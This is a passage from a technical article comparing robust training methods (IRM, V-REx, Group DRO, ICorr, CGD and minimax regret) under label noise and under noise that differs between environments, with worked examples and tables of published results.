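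V-REx reweights whole environments. In a version that averages the losses, it multiplies the ERM gradient from environment e by 1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄), where R_e is that environment's loss, R̄ is the average loss and λ is the penalty weight. With a weight of 100, the factor turns negative once an environment's loss is more than 0.005 below the average. If the loss is that low because the network has memorised more examples in that environment than in the other, training raises it again and undoes some of the memorisation. But if the network memorises equally fast in both, the losses stay equal and the penalty has no effect.

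Group DRO has no such mechanism. It minimises the loss of the worst environment, and it can reduce that loss by memorising the environment's flipped labels. Concentrating on the worst environment slows memorisation for a while, but nothing in the objective reverses it.

### Colored MNIST at rising noise levels

To test this, Qiao and Low trained small convolutional networks on Colored MNIST for 5,000 steps, with the same level of label noise, from 0 to 25%, in both training environments. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

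| Label noise | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 97.1 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| 5% | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.5 |
| 10% | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| 15% | 63.1 | 74.9 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| 25% | 39.5 | 48.3 | 57.8 | 73.2 |

Without noise the penalties bring no benefit, because the digit then predicts the label perfectly and ERM learns to use it. At 25% noise IRM led ERM by 34 points, although its results varied widely between trials, with a standard error of 9 points. Some other methods that compare environments did slightly worse than ERM at that noise level, with CORAL scoring 37.2% and Fish, which aligns gradients, 37.7%.

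Qiao and Low also measured how often each network reproduced the flipped training labels. At 25% noise, the rate was 74.5% for ERM, 54.5% for Group DRO, 41.2% for V-REx and 26.8% for IRM. They treat this as a measure of memorisation, but in the standard construction colour also agrees with most flipped labels, so a network that uses colour alone would score high without memorising any images.

The methods differ more clearly in a longer run at 25% noise. After 20,000 steps, ERM and Group DRO had memorised much of the noise, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties had not. A network that has memorised all the training data satisfies both penalties, because its loss is zero in both environments, but in these runs the penalties evidently kept training from reaching that point.

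This is good evidence that the penalties can help against a strong spurious feature when labels are noisy, but the test favoured them in two ways. Qiao and Low chose the settings on a small validation set from the test environment, which a user facing an unknown environment would not have. Noise levels were also equal across environments, which suits V-REx because it works less well when one environment is noisier than another. The penalties did not show the same advantage in Qiao and Low's experiments on real data.

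### Too few environments

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls invariant risk minimisation (IRM) "doubly underspecified" in practice, because training data cover only some environments and contain only finitely many examples from each. The shortage of environments is the more fundamental problem, since it would remain even with unlimited data from the available ones.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each feature is the label, +1 or −1, times an average strength, plus Gaussian noise. The average strength is constant across environments for invariant features but changes for environmental features, the paper's term for spurious ones. With a linear representation, the invariant classifier is the best solution to IRM only if there are more environments than environmental features.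 Otherwise, some combination of environmental features passes the test for invariance and also lowers the training loss.

Suppose, for example, that there are two environmental features, with strengths 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, each with noise of variance 1. Each feature's strength varies, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both and the sum looks invariant. If the one truly invariant feature has strength 1 and the same noise, a rule based on it errs 16% of the time, while a rule based on the sum errs 1.7% of the time, so IRM will use the sum. In a new environment with strengths of −1 and −2, that rule errs 98% of the time. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its strength there is 2.

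V-REx fails in this case too, because the sum gives equal losses in the two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to V-REx and similar methods.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a sufficient number of environments, d − r + d/r, for d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent features it keeps), though they called this result pessimistic. For their simulations with 20 inputs, 10 of which were causes, the formula gives 12 environments. With only three, IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in every setting, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller. The need for many environments is therefore a worst case. Two can be enough when there is a single spurious feature, such as colour, and its correlation with the label differs noticeably between them.

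Researchers often deliberately build training environments in which the strength of the spurious correlations varies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this when applying IRM to text classification. Someone with data from five hospitals can't control how the correlations vary or count the spurious features in the scans.

### Non-linear features

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more troubling result for non-linear features, the kind neural networks compute. They construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, and all features for inputs further away. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the invariant classifier. With 100 environmental features, one version of the construction differs from that classifier on fewer than four training inputs in a million, and the IRMv1 penalty is correspondingly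 tiny.

In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls in the outer region, where the classifier behaves like ERM. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough in the new environment, the error can exceed 97%. More training data helps little, because telling the two classifiers apart would take exponentially many examples. The problem disappears if the training environments cover the whole range of possible environments, but ERM would then do about as well.

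The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but gradient descent may not find it. Several of the non-linear networks trained on Colored MNIST mostly ignored colour. Still, a penalty close to zero does not prove invariance, so anyone who relies on IRMv1 needs another reason to think that training has found the right solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the representation can collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative, and that the optimiser may solve the non-convex problem poorly.

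### Extrapolating from similar environments

Even when there are enough environments, they may be too alike. If colour agreed with the label in 84% and 86% of cases instead of 80% and 90%, the IRMv1 penalty on the colour rule would be 25 times smaller. The digit rule would then have a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour rule only with λ above about 460.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a related limit. If the total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is at most 2Lδ in every environment, where L bounds how quickly the gradient can change. This is because a smooth loss that can't fall below zero has to flatten out as it nears zero. Any network with a very low training loss, including one that has memorised its training set, therefore has a very small penalty, whichever features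 it uses.

Their remedy applies the extrapolation idea behind V-REx to the penalty itself. Extrapolation needs a quantity that is linear in the data distribution, and a squared average is not. They therefore square the derivative for each example first and average afterwards, which gives

J_e = average of (derivative of the example's loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

J_e is never smaller than the original penalty. One version of the method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest weighted combination of the J_e, where the weights sum to 1 and some may be negative. This combination represents the worst case among a set of hypothetical environments beyond the real ones. The other version, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

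On Colored MNIST, J_e is 0.49 and 0.28 in the two environments for the colour rule described earlier, and 0.23 in both for the digit rule. The digit rule therefore has the lower sum and the lower variance. Unlike the original penalty, J_e is not zero for the digit rule, because every wrong label adds to it. The digit rule's J_e would also differ between environments if one had more label noise.

Yoshida and Slavakis tested the method on a regression problem with equal outcome noise in two environments, measuring the average squared error in the weights of the causal inputs. With input spreads of 0.2 and 1, mm-IRMv1 cut this error from 0.80 to 0.22. With more similar spreads, 0.2 and 0.6, it cut the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the causal inputs. On Colored MNIST with a larger network, v-IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. The original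 penalty had fallen almost to zero by the end of training while test accuracy stayed lower, which fits the theorem. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, neither version reached ERM's accuracy.

Extrapolation thus helps somewhat when the training environments differ in the right way but too little. It doesn't resolve the objection that there are too few of them. In the example with two environmental features, the sum of the features has exactly the same relation to the label in both training environments, and therefore in every weighted combination of those environments. Extrapolation can't help here because it works by magnifying differences between environments.

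## What happens to invariance penalties when noise differs between environments

In standard Colored MNIST, predicting the label from the digit's shape incurs no IRMv1 or V-REx penalty because the share of wrong labels is the same in every environment. If one environment is noisier than another, the invariant feature's relationship to the label also differs between them, and both methods can penalize the feature as if it were spurious.

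### One feature, two best slopes

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a single feature, also +1 or −1, agrees with it 90% of the time. The average product of the feature and the label is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In environment A, a measuring instrument records the feature exactly, and in environment B it adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1. There is no spurious feature. A predictor multiplies the recorded feature by a slope w, and its loss is half the squared error.

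For a model with one feature, *From Objectives to What Models Learn* gives the exact loss in environment e as

R_e(w) = constant − c_e·w + q_e·w²/2

where c_e is the average product of the recorded feature and the label, and q_e is the average square of the recorded feature. The added noise has nothing to do with the label, so c is 0.8 in both environments. But noise always adds to a square, so q is 1 in A and 2 in B. The best slope is c/q, which is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. No non-zero slope is best in both.

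The IRMv1 penalty squares the derivative of each loss with respect to the scale of the outputs, which here is w(qw − c). Summed over the two environments, it is

w²·[(w − 0.8)² + (2w − 0.8)²]

The first bracket is zero only at w = 0.8 and the second only at w = 0.4, so the whole penalty is zero only at w = 0. The V-REx penalty is the variance of the two losses, which differ by w²/2. This variance is w⁴/16, which is also zero only at w = 0. However, the covariance of the prediction with the label is 0.8w in both environments, whatever the slope.

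| Slope | Loss in A | Loss in B | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | Covariance in A and in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (best in A) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.0256 | 0.64 |
| 0.53 (ERM) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.040 | 0.0051 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 (best in B) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.026 | 0.0016 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strong penalties therefore push the model away from a good feature. With V-REx, the slope that minimises the total objective falls gradually, from 0.30 at a penalty weight of 100 to 0.16 at 1,000 and 0.08 at 10,000. With IRMv1, the best slope stays above 0.42 until the penalty weight reaches about 14, then drops abruptly to about 0.055. The IRMv1 penalty also has a shallow dip at 0.4, so gradient descent from a larger slope may settle there instead. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* reports a similar contrast in trained networks, where V-REx shrank features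 smoothly and IRM could drop them sharply at high penalty weights.

Shrinking the slope doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so a classifier with a slope of 0.08 is as accurate here as one with 0.8. Accuracy falls when the data also contain a spurious feature that can dominate the prediction.

### Noise in the outcome

By contrast, adding mean-zero random error to a numerical outcome in environment B changes only the constant in that environment's loss formula. The best slope is still the same in both environments, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero at that slope. But the losses now differ by a fixed amount at every slope.

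Tests on synthetic regression data agree with this. In Arjovsky's simulations, the outcome noise varied between environments in half of the settings, and IRM still had an advantage in those. V-REx does poorly on such data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explains that this is because V-REx can't distinguish a model that fits badly from data that are inherently noisy, so it may make predictions equally bad in every environment.

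Losses can differ between environments even when the instruments and labellers are the same. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) points out that this happens when one environment has more of the hard examples. Suppose the best possible rule errs on 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If hard cases make up 20% of one environment and 80% of another, the rule's error is 16% in the first and 34% in the second, and V-REx penalises the rule for the gap.

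Unequal losses can also mislead IRM when more than one predictor is invariant. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed two features that each have a fixed relation to the label. A predictor based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of one based on the second varies from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the training environments come from the low end of that range, IRM picks the second predictor, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

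### Penalising differences in covariance: ICorr

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, a paper revised in 2025, turned the last column of the table above into a method. ICorr, short for invariant correlation, is

minimise Σ R_e(f) + λ · Var(ρ_1, …, ρ_m), where ρ_e = average of (f(x) − average f)·y in environment e

Despite the name, ρ_e is a covariance, because the formula doesn't divide by the spread of the predictions. Dividing would defeat the purpose, because in the example the true correlation between the recorded feature and the label is 0.8 in A but 0.57 in B.

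Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that the desired predictor has the same ρ_e in every environment. It rests on these assumptions:

- The outcome is y = γᵀx̂ + η, where x̂ stands for the true invariant features, γ for their fixed weights and η for noise with the same distribution everywhere.
- The recorded invariant features are x̂ plus Gaussian noise. The mean and variance of this noise can differ between environments, but it is independent of the outcome.
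- The spurious features depend on the outcome in a way that varies between environments.
- The model receives a mixture of all the recorded features, and some function can recover the recorded invariant features from it.

The desired predictor applies the weights γ to the recorded invariant features. Its covariance with y is Var(γᵀx̂) in every environment, because independent noise adds nothing to the covariance. Jin and colleagues also prove that noise can make this predictor violate the conditions behind IRMv1, V-REx and several other methods.

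This makes equal covariance a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. A predictor that ignores its input satisfies it, since its covariance is zero everywhere. The sum of two spurious features also satisfies it in the earlier example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, where one feature weakened by as much as the other strengthened. In the one-feature example every slope satisfies it, so ICorr gives the same answer as ERM, 0.53. It's also debatable whether the theorem's predictor, which has a slope of 0.8, is desirable, because its loss in environment B is 0.50, the same as always predicting zero.

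The notation also assumes that the true features x̂ have the same distribution in every environment. If their spread changes, so does their covariance with the outcome. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the correct predictor is the cause X1, whose covariance with the outcome is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The ICorr penalty on this predictor is therefore large, while the IRMv1 penalty is zero. ICorr can handle differences in measurement noise between environments but, unlike IRM, not differences in the distribution of the inputs.

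### Adding a spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs of +1 or −1, one for the digit and one for the colour. In their main example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. IRMv1 fails even though the only noise, the 10% disagreement between digit and label, is the same in every environment.

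Let the digit have weight w₁ and the colour weight w₂, and let b be the average product of colour and label in an environment. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is then

w₁² + w₂² − 0.8w₁ + (1.6w₁ − 1)·b·w₂

Setting w₁ to 0.625 makes the last bracket zero, so b drops out, and a colour weight of 0.33 makes the rest zero too. The resulting predictor uses colour but has no penalty in any environment, however strongly colour and label agree. Its training losses are 0.15 and 0.17, against 0.18 for the best predictor that uses only the digit, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective. Adding environments doesn't help unless colour is much less reliable in them. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 with a very large penalty still selects this predictor, however many environments they add, if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each added environment.

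The spurious solution exists only if the digit agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. In standard Colored MNIST they agree 75% of the time, so the spurious solution does not exist, which helps explain why IRMv1 appeared to perform so well there.

Jin and colleagues repeated this test, then added noise to both inputs. The noise had mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one training environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other. The table gives their published losses for very large penalty weights, measured on noise-free test data. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.50.

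| Method | Clean training, colour wrong 70% of the time | Clean training, colour wrong 90% | Noisy training, colour wrong 70% | Noisy training, colour wrong 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| V-REx | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ICorr | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the clean case, IRMv1 does worse than ERM (0.32 against 0.26, and 0.38 against 0.30). The gap comes entirely from confidence, because both predictors choose the class the digit indicates and are right 90% of the time.

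The ICorr result is easy to confirm, because the ICorr penalty is zero only if the colour weight is zero, with or without noise. But the four entries of 0.50 look wrong. They rely on the claim in the paper's appendix that, with noise, the other two penalties are zero only when both weights are zero. By the appendix's own equations, the IRMv1 penalty is also zero when the weights are about 0.416 on the digit and 0.462 on the colour. This predictor's training losses are about 0.19 and 0.22, much lower than with zero weights, so training with IRMv1 would produce it instead. Its test losses are 0.48 and 0.61, and its prediction matches the colour whenever the digit and colour disagree.

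The V-REx penalty is zero along a whole curve of weights. The weights on that curve with the lowest training loss are about 0.71 on the digit and 0.18 on the colour, and they give test losses of 0.23 and 0.26. V-REx therefore loses most of its advantage over ERM in this example, but its weights don't shrink to zero.

The corrected figures show that a model with two features can use the spurious one to offset the difference in noise, whereas a model with one feature can satisfy either penalty only by ignoring that feature. For IRMv1, using the spurious feature is the worse outcome, because a predictor that follows colour performs worse in the test environment than one that predicts nothing.

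### Sampling error has the same effect

An invariance penalty can fail even when the true noise levels are the same. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour. An exact version of IRMv1, which requires every derivative to be zero, then returned the zero predictor, because it had only two weights with which to satisfy three conditions.

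Deviations of this size are ordinary, since a rate of 25% estimated from 7,500 examples has a standard error of half a percentage point. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight tolerates such errors, and Kamath and colleagues suggest that the weight should grow with the sample size. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) reports that useful features began to degrade at a lower penalty weight with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. A large weight is therefore riskier when environments are small, although in Colored MNIST IRMv1 ignores colour only when the weight is large.

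### Colored MNIST with one noisy environment

Jin and colleagues also trained small networks on Colored MNIST, leaving the images clean in the first training environment and adding Gaussian noise to those in the second. They ran each method 100 times. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on clean test images, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. Fishr matches the variance of the gradients across environments.

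| Method | No noise | Noise of variance 0.5 in one environment | Noise of variance 1 in one environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 27.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| V-REx | 69.0 | 43.2 | 33.0 |
| Fishr | 69.1 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| ICorr | 68.3 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

Noise in a single environment removes nearly all of IRMv1's 40-point lead over ERM. ICorr does clearly better than the rest, but its 53.7% accuracy is much closer to chance than to the 75% ceiling for the digit rule. With the stronger noise, ICorr's average accuracy is below chance, so in many runs the network must still have relied on colour. ICorr's accuracy also varied widely between runs, from 26.7% to 69.4% with noise of variance 0.5.

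On test images with noise of variance 0.5, the same ICorr networks averaged 57.2% and the V-REx networks 42.0%. Results were similar with Poisson and uniform noise, where ICorr averaged 53% to 54% and V-REx 45% to 46%.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Jin and colleagues kept the training settings from the original IRM and V-REx experiments and changed only the penalty. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky's group had tuned those settings on clean Colored MNIST. A penalty weight that suits clean data can be far too high when noise differs between environments. Retuning each method for the noisy data might have narrowed the gap.

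### Tests on photographs and other data

The evidence beyond Colored MNIST is weaker. Jin and colleagues added a different amount of Gaussian noise to each environment of two DomainBed datasets, PACS and VLCS (which combines four collections of photographs). Averaged over the four held-out environments, ICorr scored 89.5% on noisy PACS and 80.4% on noisy VLCS, compared with 87.0% and 78.0% for ERM and 87.8% and 78.4% for V-REx. For every method, they selected the network to report by its accuracy on validation data from the test environment. This doesn't obviously favour ICorr, but it isn't possible in practice. The published results also have no error margins, and chance could produce ICorr's 2.4-point lead over ERM on VLCS.

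Two further experiments used datasets with known spurious features. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits, which were to be classified by blond or dark hair. ICorr beat ERM by 0.7 to 1.3 points in the four comparisons. On one version of noisy Waterbirds, for example, it scored 96.4%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.3% for Group DRO.

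These figures are average accuracies, which can hide failures on water birds photographed on land. The comparison leaves out worst-group accuracy, the measure that Group DRO is designed to improve.

The theorem also assumes that noise is independent of the label, and these two experiments violate that assumption. In the first version of Waterbirds, the training photographs of water birds had noise of variance 0.2 and those of land birds 0.4, so the amount of noise predicted the label. At test, both classes had noise of variance 0.6. The experiments therefore partly measure how well each method ignores a new spurious feature, and they provide little evidence about environments of unequal quality.

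Jin and colleagues also report gains on two artificial tasks. The first used a set of points arranged in 30 environments, with noisy training data from the first six. Adding the ICorr penalty to an existing method for adapting to new environments improved its accuracy on this task. In the second, a small regression problem, ICorr had an average loss of 0.66 over five runs, compared with 0.82 for PAIR, which balances the training loss against invariance penalties.

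### When the labels are noisier in one environment

None of the ICorr experiments varied the rate of wrong labels between environments. In Colored MNIST, the rate was 25% in every environment. Unequal label noise is common, however, and *Noise-Aware Generalization* reports that methods designed only for distribution shift work less well when labels are also noisy.

The loss formula shows why the covariance does not help here. Flipping labels at random lowers c, the average product of feature and label, and leaves q unchanged. Suppose the digit determines the correct label exactly, and 10% of labels are flipped in one environment and 40% in the other. With labels coded as +1 and −1, c for the digit is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If colour agrees with the recorded label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, c for colour is 0.6 and 0.8. Colour then looks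 like the more stable feature, because its c varies less between environments than the digit's.

With the slope that ERM would choose for each feature alone, 0.5 for the digit and 0.7 for colour, the penalties are these:

| Rule | Average loss | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | ICorr penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 0.375 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Colour | 0.255 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |

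V-REx and ICorr have identical penalties because only c differs between the environments. All three penalties are about 4.6 times as large for the digit as for colour, and the loss is also lower for colour. Raising the penalty weight therefore only strengthens the preference for colour, the spurious rule, over the digit. If colour were absent, ERM would cope with these flips, but V-REx, IRMv1 and ICorr would still penalise the digit for the difference in label quality.

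## The case for guarding against the worst environment: loss or regret

Invariance penalties push a predictor to behave alike in every environment, which even a good predictor can't do when noise levels differ. Distributionally robust methods instead let performance vary between environments and try to make the worst result as good as possible. How well they handle uneven noise depends on whether the worst result means the highest loss or the highest regret, which is how far the loss exceeds the lowest achievable in the same environment.

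### Group DRO and the mixtures it covers

Group DRO uses the raw loss:

minimise max R_e(f) over f, where the maximum is over the training environments e

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, describe its simplest version, in which each training step has three parts:

1. Measure the average loss in each environment.
2. Pick the environment j with the highest loss.
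3. Take a gradient step on that environment alone, θ ← θ − η∇R_j(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the step size.

A smoother version keeps a weight for each environment, multiplies it by exp(step size × loss) at every step, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.1 and losses that stay at 0.7 and 0.3, the ratio of the two weights grows by about 4% per step and exceeds 50 to 1 after 100 steps.

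Group DRO minimises a predictor's highest loss across the training environments. The loss on any mixture of these environments can't exceed that highest loss, so Group DRO gives the best possible guarantee over all mixtures. ERM minimises the loss for only the mixture in the training data.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which the difference is large. The input x is spread evenly between −4 and 4. The outcome is x times a slope, plus noise of variance 0.25, and the slope depends on the environment and on the sign of x. The last two columns give the squared error, calculated from these slopes, of the predictors that minimise the average loss and the worst loss.

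| Environment | Slope for x < 0 | Slope for x > 0 | Best average predictor, loss | Best worst-case predictor, loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −0.5 | 4 | 25.3 | 16.6 |
| Second | 3 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Average | | | 13.0 | 13.9 |

The second and third environments are similar, so pooling fits them well and the first less well. Guarding against the worst case cuts the highest loss by a third but raises the average loss by 7%.

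Freni and colleagues came close to these values with random forests. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. They grew the trees in the usual way and then recomputed the constants to minimise the highest loss. This reduced the highest loss from 24.9 to 16.8 but raised the average from 12.8 to 13.7. In a separate test with five identical environments, and therefore no shift, the adjusted forest performed as well as the ordinary one.

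The guarantee doesn't extend beyond mixtures, so it doesn't cover the test environment in Colored MNIST, where colour is far less reliable than in either training environment. The colour rule's worst training error is 20% and the digit rule's is 25%, so Group DRO selects the colour rule, just as ERM does.

Defining the groups by label and colour together changes the result. The colour rule is then always right in two of the four groups and always wrong in the other two, while the digit rule is wrong 25% of the time in every group. Group DRO therefore selects the digit rule, and the test environment is a mixture of the four groups. But someone must first identify colour as the suspect feature and record it for every training example.

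### When one group has wrong labels

Piratla and colleagues tested Group DRO on a small problem with one noisy group. Each example has two inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its label is 1 if their sum is positive. The first two groups have 450 examples each and the third has 100. In the first group, 20% of the training labels are flipped at random. All three groups follow the same rule, so a model could learn it from the clean groups alone.

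A linear classifier cannot memorise the flipped labels, so the first group's loss stayed above the other groups' losses throughout training. Group DRO put all the training weight on that group and none on the 550 clean examples.

On clean test data, its worst-group loss (cross-entropy, averaged over six runs) was 0.35. Overcautious predictions can account for almost all of this loss, because a classifier with exactly the right boundary but confidence fitted to labels that are wrong 20% of the time has a loss of about 0.36 on clean labels. The learned weights also varied a good deal between runs.

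One response to this failure is to limit which groups the maximum can range over. Piratla's group instead changed how training picks a group. Their method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), picks the group whose gradient step would most reduce the total loss of all the groups. To a first approximation, this is the group j with the largest value of

Σ g_i · g_j, summed over all groups i

where g_i is the gradient of group i's loss. A group scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the others'. Because this choice can be erratic, the method in practice keeps a weight α_i for each group and updates it by

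α_i ← α_i · exp(s · Σ √(R_i R_j) · cos(g_i, g_j)), summed over all groups j

where s is a step size and cos(g_i, g_j) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. If the gradients of different groups are at right angles, only the term with j = i remains. The exponent is then s · R_i, which is Group DRO's smoother update.

In the noisy-group test, all the groups' gradients point the same way at first. Once the classifier becomes more confident than the noisy labels justify, the noisy group's gradient reverses, while the clean groups' gradients still push towards more confidence. Suppose the loss is then 0.60 in the noisy group and 0.25 in each clean one, and the gradients are exactly opposite. The sum in the exponent is −0.17 for the noisy group and 0.11 for each clean group, so the weight shifts to the clean groups. Group DRO would compare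 only the losses, 0.60 and 0.25, and shift weight to the noisy group.

CGD's worst-group loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Group DRO, and the variance of the learned weights fell from 1.88 to 0.32. In a version with MNIST images and an 18-layer network, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.8%.

The published comparison leaves out ERM, which would probably have done as well as CGD. Across all 1,000 pooled examples, 9% of the labels are flipped. A classifier with the right boundary and its confidence fitted to that rate has a loss of about 0.23 on clean labels. The test is good evidence that uneven noise harms Group DRO, but it doesn't show that CGD improves on pooling.

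CGD also depends on most of the groups being clean. With two noisy groups and one clean group, the same losses give sums of 0.81 for each noisy group and −0.52 for the clean one. Piratla's group prove that CGD converges to a point where the gradient of the average group loss is zero. Environment-balanced ERM minimises that same average, so CGD does not aim at the worst case.

A very small group can distort Group DRO in the same way as a noisy one. In another test, three groups with 499, 499 and 2 examples followed slightly different rules, with the second group's rule midway between the other two. Group DRO split its weight equally between the first and third groups, so each example in the third counted about 250 times as much as one in the first. CGD trained mostly on the second group and had a worst-group loss of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for Group DRO.

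Some groups can be noisier than others even if labelling errors are equally common everywhere, because when groups are defined by label, a wrong label puts an example in the wrong group. If 2% of 1,000 photographs of cows on grass are labelled "camel", 20 cows join the group of camels on grass. If that group has 40 real camels, a third of its labels are wrong.

### A guarantee under arbitrary label noise

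Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that a single neuron can be trained efficiently even if the labels are wrong in any pattern, including one chosen by an adversary. The neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Even with one neuron, gradient descent can get stuck where the squared error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible.

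Let OPT be the loss that the best neuron for the Group DRO objective has in its worst group. Take the mixture of groups that is worst for that neuron. The trained neuron's loss on this mixture is then at most

C · OPT + ε

where ε shrinks with more data and more training steps. The theorem assumes that extreme inputs are rare and that the inputs vary in every direction. C doesn't depend on the number of groups or inputs, but the formula in the proof puts it above a trillion even for normally distributed inputs. Cao and colleagues say that they made no attempt to reduce it. No efficient algorithm can achieve C = 1 in this setting, even with only one group.

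The theorem shows that Group DRO can be computationally tractable even with wrong labels, but a noisy group can still dominate. If one group has noise of variance 1 and another of variance 0.01, OPT is at least 1, and the bound allows a large loss in both groups. Noise also affects the benchmark, which is the neuron that minimises the highest raw loss.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimising the highest regret instead of the highest loss:

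minimise max [R_e(f) − lowest R_e of any available predictor] over f

They call this minimax regret optimisation. Their Proposition 1 shows the difference with two environments and squared error. In the first environment, the outcome is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The only candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Worst loss | Regret, first | Regret, second | Worst regret |
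| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Both predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, have their highest loss in the second, noisy environment, where 0.25 of the loss is unavoidable. Group DRO therefore chooses 0.6, although its loss is only 0.03 lower than that of 0.3 in the noisy environment and is 0.21 higher in the clean one. Minimax regret chooses 0.3.

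The result does not depend on the short list of candidates. If any number is allowed, Group DRO chooses 0.5, the mean of the noisy environment, and has a regret of 0.16 in the clean one. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 in each environment. Environment-balanced ERM also chooses 0.3 here, because the average of two means is their midpoint. With three or more environments, as in the simulation with different slopes, balanced ERM and minimax regret usually differ.

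*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) gives a starker example. One classifier has error rates of 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in four environments, and another guesses at random, with an error rate of 1/2 in all of them. Their worst errors are the same, so Group DRO ranks them equally. But the first has no regret in any environment, while the second has a worst regret of 1/2. Montasser and colleagues also prove that if the environments are known transformations of the training data, such as rotations of an image, a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² is enough to bring the worst regret within ε of its lowest possible value.

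To train with minimax regret, Agarwal and Zhang first fit a separate predictor in each environment to estimate its noise floor. They then alternate between fitting a predictor to the weighted data and multiplying each environment's weight by exp(step size × estimated regret). This procedure differs from the smoother version of Group DRO only in subtracting the noise floor from each environment's loss. The result is always equivalent to ERM with some set of environment weights. In the example with every number available, those weights are equal, whereas Group DRO puts all the weight on the noisy environment.

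With enough data, a predictor trained for minimax regret has regret in every environment close to the best achievable worst-case regret. Suppose two environments have the same true mean, but the outcomes have variance 1 in one and 100 in the other. The bound on the loss in the quieter environment is slightly above 1 for minimax regret, but slightly above 100 for Group DRO. Group DRO may do better than its bound there, but doing so does not improve its objective.

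Regret can also be easier to estimate than loss, because when two predictors are compared on the same examples, much of the noise affects both losses equally and cancels. If the loss is squared error and the set of available predictors includes any average of two of its members, the estimation error in the regret bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, while the corresponding error in the worst loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n.

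### When minimising the worst loss is the better choice

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours Group DRO, with two environments and three predictors, f1, f2 and f3. One of the losses is 0.5 plus a small amount, set to 0.01 here.

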